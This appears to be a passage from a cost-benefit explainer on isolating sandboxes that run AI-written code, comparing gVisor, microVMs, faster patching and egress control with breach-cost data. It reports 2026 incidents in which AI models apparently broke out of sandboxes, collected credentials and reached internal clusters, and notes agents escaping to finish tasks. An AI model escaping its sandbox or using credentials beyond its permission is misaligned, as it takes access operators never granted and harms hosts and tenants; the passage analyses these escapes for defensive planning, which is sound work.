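| From 2% to 1% | $4.4 million | $9.4 million | $14.4 million |
| From 1% to 0.2% | $5.5 million | $11.7 million | $18.0 million |

The first and last rows both remove 80% of the risk, but in the last row the loss from an escape must be five times as large to justify the cost of isolation. A vendor's claim to prevent 80% of escapes is therefore of little use to a buyer who doesn't know the starting risk.

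An operator who already accepts gVisor should test each step separately. Suppose gVisor costs $40,000 in debugging and cuts the chance of an escape from 5% to 2%. It then breaks even if an escape would cost about $1.3 million. Moving on to microVMs costs another $103,800 and cuts the chance from 2% to 1%, so that step breaks even at about $10.4 million. But if gVisor cuts the chance only to 4%, the break-even losses become $4 million for gVisor and about $3.5 million for the move to microVMs, and going straight to microVMs looks better. The dispute over whether gVisor is enough is largely about how much it reduces the chance of an escape, which nobody has measured.

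Weighing the cost against the risk is much easier for a company that buys its sandboxes, because some providers charge no more for a microVM than others charge for an ordinary container. When the extra cost is close to zero, even a tiny cut in risk justifies it. The decision is difficult mainly for operators who would have to build a microVM service or move to one.

### What an escape would cost

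After an escape, the operator has to find out what the attacker reached, usually with help from outside investigators. Engineers then have to wipe the hosts, because an attacker with root access may have left hidden programs there. They also have to replace every password and key within the attacker's reach. The service may be offline during this work. The operator has to notify the affected customers, some of whom may sue.

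These invented figures extend the example:

| Part of the loss | Assumed cost to the operator |
|---|---|
| Investigation | $200,000 |
| Rebuilding hosts | $50,000 |
| Replacing credentials | $50,000 |
| Downtime | $200,000 |
| Notification | $500 for each tenant exposed |
| Legal claims | $4,500 for each tenant exposed |
| Harm to others | Not counted unless they recover it from the operator |

The first four rows add up to $500,000. If the escape exposes 500 tenants, notification and legal claims add $2.5 million, for a total of $3 million. The cut from 5% to 1% is then worth $120,000 a year. That is less than the first year's cost of $143,800 but more than the second year's $93,800, so the microVMs roughly break even over two years.

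Insurance claims show which parts of the loss tend to grow large. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* covers 69,683 American claims for incidents between January 2019 and October 2025, of which 38,181 had recorded losses. Its data came from CyberAcuView, an organisation founded by cyber insurers. More than 60% of claims included incident response, at a median cost of about $25,000. About 10% included lost business from downtime, but downtime made up around 22% of all the money lost. Third-party claims, such as lawsuits, appeared in 6.4% of cases. Their median was $22,000, but the most expensive exceeded $4.1 million.

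Legal costs can also grow with the number of people whose data is in the sandbox. There may be far more of them than tenants, since one customer's spreadsheet could easily contain 10,000 names. The insurer Chubb gives the example of an American suit with 10,000 claimants, in which filing fees alone can exceed $10 million before anyone hears the merits, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Average Cyber Insurance Losses Increase Despite Fewer Claims*.

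### How the number of tenants changes the answer

With the assumed costs, the value of the boundary rises steadily with the number of tenants an escape exposes:

| Tenants exposed | Loss per escape | Yearly value of a cut from 5% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $505,000 | $20,200 |
| 50 | $750,000 | $30,000 |
| 119 | $1.1 million | $43,800 |
| 500 | $3.0 million | $120,000 |
| 619 | $3.6 million | $143,800 |

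MicroVMs recover the cost of the extra host if an escape would expose at least 119 tenants, and their full first-year cost if it would expose at least 619. With one tenant per host, they wouldn't recover even the hardware cost.

An operator can use the same arithmetic to look for cheaper changes. For example, moving free trial accounts to a separate host leaves the chance of an escape about the same, but an anonymous attacker who escapes would find only other trial accounts. If the current hosts are full, the move requires one more host and very little engineering.

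The table assumes that the attacker stays on one host. The Stack reports that in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's models collected credentials and reached several internal clusters from one machine. An operator should therefore count every tenant that an attacker could reach with the credentials on a host. Removing a password that gives access to the whole fleet may reduce the loss more than any change to the isolation boundary.

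### What surveys and insurance claims show

IBM (2026) puts the average cost of a data breach at $4.99 million. That is 12% more than a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *The Average Cost of a Data Breach Rises to $5 Million*. The figure comes from a study by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, of 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM, which sells security products, sponsored and analysed the research.

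Insurers' figures for smaller companies are far lower. NetDiligence's *Cyber Claims Study 2025 Report* (2025) analyses 10,402 claims, supplied by insurers, from incidents between 2020 and 2024. The average loss was $264,000 for companies with less than $2 billion in annual revenue and $10.3 million for larger ones. NetDiligence sells services for preparing for and responding to cyber incidents. The insurer At-Bay reports an average of $221,000 across its claims, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks* (2026).

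The average loss can be much higher than the median. In Verizon's data, half of the claims with losses cost less than $83,000, but one in ten cost more than $920,000 and one in forty more than $5 million. Verizon's researchers did not publish the average because they feared that people would quote it without the other figures, but they say it has seven figures, which makes it at least 12 times the median.

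The break-even test needs the average cost of an escape rather than the median. Suppose nine escapes cost $80,000 each and a tenth costs $10 million. The median is $80,000, but the average is about $1.07 million, so an operator who budgets for the median ignores the $10 million escape. However, a few disasters can dominate an average. NetDiligence's figure for large companies includes one claim of just over $500 million, and without it their average would fall from $10.3 million to about $8.2 million.

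The median loss also depends on which incidents researchers count. Cyentia's *Information Risk Insights Study 2025* (2025) puts it at nearly $3 million, about 36 times Verizon's figure, probably mainly because the samples differ. The full report, Cyentia's *IRIS 2025* (2025), covers significant incidents that became public, about 3,000 a quarter, while Verizon's data includes thousands of small claims that never made the news.

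| Source and sample | Statistic | Loss per incident | Yearly value of a cut from 5% to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, American insurance claims | Median | $83,000 | $3,320 |
| NetDiligence, revenue under $2 billion | Average | $264,000 | $10,560 |
| Cyentia, significant public incidents | Median | Nearly $3 million | Nearly $120,000 |
| IBM, breached organisations | Average | $4.99 million | $199,600 |
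| NetDiligence, revenue of $2 billion or more | Average | $10.3 million | $412,000 |

Whether the $143,800 is justified therefore depends on which survey the operator uses. For most small companies, the NetDiligence average is a better starting point than IBM's, and by that figure the microVMs are a poor investment. Only 4% of smaller companies' claims in the NetDiligence data reached $1 million. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study 2025 Report* (2025), a summary of the same data, reports that 0.7% reached $5 million, compared with 24% of large companies' claims.

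When personal data was involved, NetDiligence's average loss for smaller companies was $631,000. That is still well below the break-even loss, but the average covers every kind of business, and few of them would keep 500 customers' files on one machine.

None of these sources reports sandbox escapes separately. Most of the insured losses came from ransomware and email fraud, which can do different damage from a sandbox escape. Verizon describes its figures as minimums, because policies have limits and don't cover some losses, such as harm to a company's reputation.

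Costs are also diverging by company size. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Chubb's average claim for American companies with at least $1 billion in revenue doubled in 2025 to about $4.4 million, while its average for small American companies fell by about a third. NetDiligence (2026) released a new edition of its study in September, and an operator should check the latest figures for companies of its size before doing the calculation.

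### The disruption after the 2026 incidents

The largest costs of that summer's incidents, such as paused training, may never appear in an insurance claim. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in August 2026. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In late September, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI paused training of its latest models again and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

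Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. At the example's rate of $100 an hour, they cost about $30 million a year, or $7.5 million for three months. Some of that work would have been worth doing anyway, so not all of that money is lost. But the move delays whatever the engineers were building before, and that delay may cost more than their salaries.

None of this followed a failure of a kernel boundary, so these costs belong in the test when it is applied to network controls, not microVMs. They are a very good reason to spend more on network controls.

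They are also of little use for a company that only runs sandboxes and trains no models. Such a company would instead lose a few weeks of work on new features, plus sales when customers ask what happened.

### How little anyone knows about the probability

Suppose an operator's hosts have run for 300 host-years (for example, 100 hosts for three years) without an escape. If each host had a 1% chance of an escape every year, the chance of such a record would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. So, with 95% confidence, the true rate is no higher than about 1% per host per year.

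That is a weak guarantee for a whole fleet. A 1% yearly risk on each of five hosts allows almost a 5% chance of an escape somewhere in the fleet each year, which is the starting risk in the example. Five hosts would take 60 years to accumulate 300 host-years. To show that microVMs had reduced the fleet's yearly risk to 1%, the operator would need about 300 years without an escape.

Hosts don't fail independently and conditions change over time, though the calculation assumes otherwise. Hosts that run the same kernel share its flaws, so an attacker with one exploit may be able to break into all of them in the same week. Januscape was in Linux for 16 years before it became public, and a host could have gone that whole time without an escape. Attackers also improve, so three years without an escape while running older models are poor evidence about the next three.

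A clean record may also mean only that nobody noticed an escape. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that proper monitoring would have alerted OpenAI the moment its agents broke out, though he was judging from outside OpenAI. For any operator, a count of zero is weak evidence that no escapes happened unless the team has tested its alarms.

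As a rough comparison, about 0.32% of policyholders at the cyber insurer Coalition made a ransomware claim in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Backup strategies are working, and ransomware gangs are responding with data theft* (2026). The 5% in the example is about 15 times that rate, so it looks too high for an internal tool. It's easier to defend for a public service that runs strangers' code all day in ordinary containers. If the starting risk were only 0.32%, even a perfect boundary at $143,800 would pay for itself only if an escape caused a loss of at least about $45 million.

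Nobody can measure the probability of an escape well, so a team can instead calculate how much microVMs would have to reduce it to justify their cost. With a $3 million loss, microVMs pay for themselves in the first year if they reduce the yearly risk by 4.8 percentage points, and in later years if they reduce it by 3.1. The team can then discuss whether its own service is plausibly risky enough for a reduction that large. This won't settle every argument, but it is more honest than choosing a probability to get the desired answer.

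### What a $250,000 bounty suggests

Google paid $250,000 for the report of Januscape, according to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026). The payment is a rough indication of what an unknown KVM escape is worth. Someone who finds one can sell it legally for about that much, so using it in an attack is worthwhile only if they expect to gain more.

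Most criminals have little reason to make that trade. Coalition reports that 14% of ransomware victims paid, and that the average payment was $355,000. That is about $50,000 per victim, so an attacker would need around five victims to match the bounty. Criminals also have many cheaper ways in. In At-Bay's data, 87% of ransomware claims began with remote access services, such as the systems staff use to connect from home. The bounty is therefore modest evidence that few ordinary criminals will use an unknown KVM flaw against a small sandbox company.

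The bounty doesn't measure the cost of using a known flaw. Once somebody publishes an exploit, attacking an unpatched host costs almost nothing. The bounty may also be much higher than the cost of finding the flaw, and an attacker can use one exploit against many operators before anyone patches the flaw. A government that wants a particular customer's files may not care about the price.

Capable models could lower the cost of finding flaws further. If a model could find a similar flaw with $25,000 of computing time, an attacker would need only one average ransomware victim to make a profit. Google and Linux's developers can run the same models, so unknown flaws might also become rarer and more valuable. Which effect is larger will probably vary from year to year, so an operator shouldn't assume that the price of an escape will stay near $250,000.

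An agent that breaks out of its sandbox to finish a task doesn't compare its costs with a bounty. The operator pays for its computing time, and the agent may keep trying until the session ends. A limit on time and spending may therefore deter this kind of escape better than the market price of an exploit.

### Losses that other people bear

The operator's own test leaves out losses to its customers and to the people whose data is in those customers' files. Verizon's data includes incidents in which attackers compromised a hosting or service provider and also harmed its customers. The median loss was about $141,000, and the top 2.5% exceeded $12 million.

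Suppose that in the $3 million escape, seven of the 500 tenants each lose $141,000 that they can't recover from the operator. The total loss rises to almost $4 million, and cutting the annual chance of an escape from 5% to 1% is worth about $159,000 a year to the operator and tenants combined, which is more than the first-year cost of $143,800. But the operator saves only $120,000 of that, so if it counts only its own losses, it would reasonably decline to buy the boundary, even though its customers would benefit.

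The gap is larger for a company with few assets. If it has $1 million and faces claims of $3 million, its owners lose at most $1 million, and the cut in risk is worth only $40,000 a year to them. Insurance helps, but in NetDiligence's data, payouts covered 69% of losses at smaller companies and 27% at large ones. Customers can protect themselves by specifying the type of isolation in the contract and requiring the provider to carry enough insurance.

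Hugging Face was a different kind of outsider because it wasn't a tenant on OpenAI's hosts. An operator that wants to count harm to such organisations should do so when deciding how much to spend on egress control.

### The Gordon–Loeb limit

In *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb model how much a company should spend to prevent a loss. They assume that each extra dollar of security spending reduces the risk by less than the one before, so the company spends until the next dollar would reduce the expected loss by less than a dollar. For the two families of risk curves they studied, the best amount never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss without the spending.

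In the example, a 5% chance of losing $3 million is an expected loss of $150,000 a year, so the limit is about $55,000. The extra host costs less than that, but the full first-year cost of $143,800 is well over it. For that amount to fall within the limit, an escape would have to cost at least $7.8 million, more than twice the break-even loss.

The two tests differ because the break-even test compares the boundary with doing nothing, while Gordon and Loeb's limit applies to the best amount to spend when a company can buy any amount of protection.

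The limit doesn't always hold. Jan Willemson gave a counterexample in 2006 where the best amount to spend reaches 50% of the expected loss, and he brought it close to 100% by slightly relaxing the model's assumptions. Spending on isolation can exceed the limit because half a microVM service gives no protection. Suppose an escape would cost $4 million, microVMs cut the annual chance of one from 5% to 1%, and no cheaper measure has any effect. MicroVMs would then reduce the expected loss by $160,000 a year for $143,800, so the operator should buy them, even though that price is 72% of the $200,000 expected loss without them.

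In practice, the operator can usually take cheaper measures, such as using gVisor, patching faster, exposing fewer tenants or restricting the network. Exceeding the 37% limit is therefore a poor reason to reject microVMs outright, but it should prompt the team to check those options first.

### Where the next dollar does most

This example uses invented figures to compare three ways to spend the money. An escape costs $3 million, and a theft or an attack over the permitted network costs $1 million.

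| Measure | First-year cost | Assumed cut in yearly risk | Yearly saving | Saving per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter egress control | $20,000 | Network incidents, from 10% to 5% | $50,000 | $2.50 |
| Faster patching, with a spare host | $63,800 | Escapes, from 5% to 2% | $90,000 | $1.41 |
| MicroVMs | $143,800 | Escapes, from 5% to 1% | $120,000 | $0.83 |
| MicroVMs after faster patching | $143,800 | Escapes, from 2% to 0.5% | $45,000 | $0.31 |

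As the last row shows, an operator can't add the savings from patching and microVMs together, because the two measures prevent some of the same escapes. Whichever comes second prevents fewer escapes than it would alone.

The evidence supports putting egress control first. It would have addressed the routes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models used, and much of it is configuration rather than new hardware. Keirstead argues that OpenAI's sandbox didn't need its package proxy. In his design, the agent asks a person or another agent outside the sandbox for a package, and they put it in a folder that the agent can only read. For the riskiest tests, he mentions a hardware data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction. A small company won't need the diode, but it can set up the read-only folder in an afternoon.

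IBM's findings also point to causes other than the kernel. More than 20% of the organisations in its study reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. The two most common causes, at 27% each, were mistakes in cloud configuration and compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins. These are survey answers about AI systems in general, so they don't show how often model-written code escapes.

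Good evidence also supports patching. Attackers now gain initial access through software flaws 31% of the time, up from about 20% a year earlier, according to Verizon (2026). IBM found that only 18% of organisations use AI agents to manage vulnerabilities, while more than half use them to detect and contain attacks.

But patching can't stop an attacker who uses a flaw before the fix arrives, as ordinary container users learned from Copy Fail. If faster patching cuts the risk of an escape only from 5% to 4%, it saves $30,000 a year, or $0.47 per dollar spent. MicroVMs could still cut the remaining risk from 4% to 1% and save $0.63 per dollar spent. That is a better return than patching, although neither pays for itself in the first year.

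To find out which case is closer to its own, an operator can look up when each 2026 flaw became public, when a fix became available for its hosts, and when those hosts restarted with the fix. If the hosts were exposed mostly after the fix became available, the money is better spent on faster patching. If most of the exposed days came before the fix, it is better spent on a boundary that keeps the script away from the faulty code.
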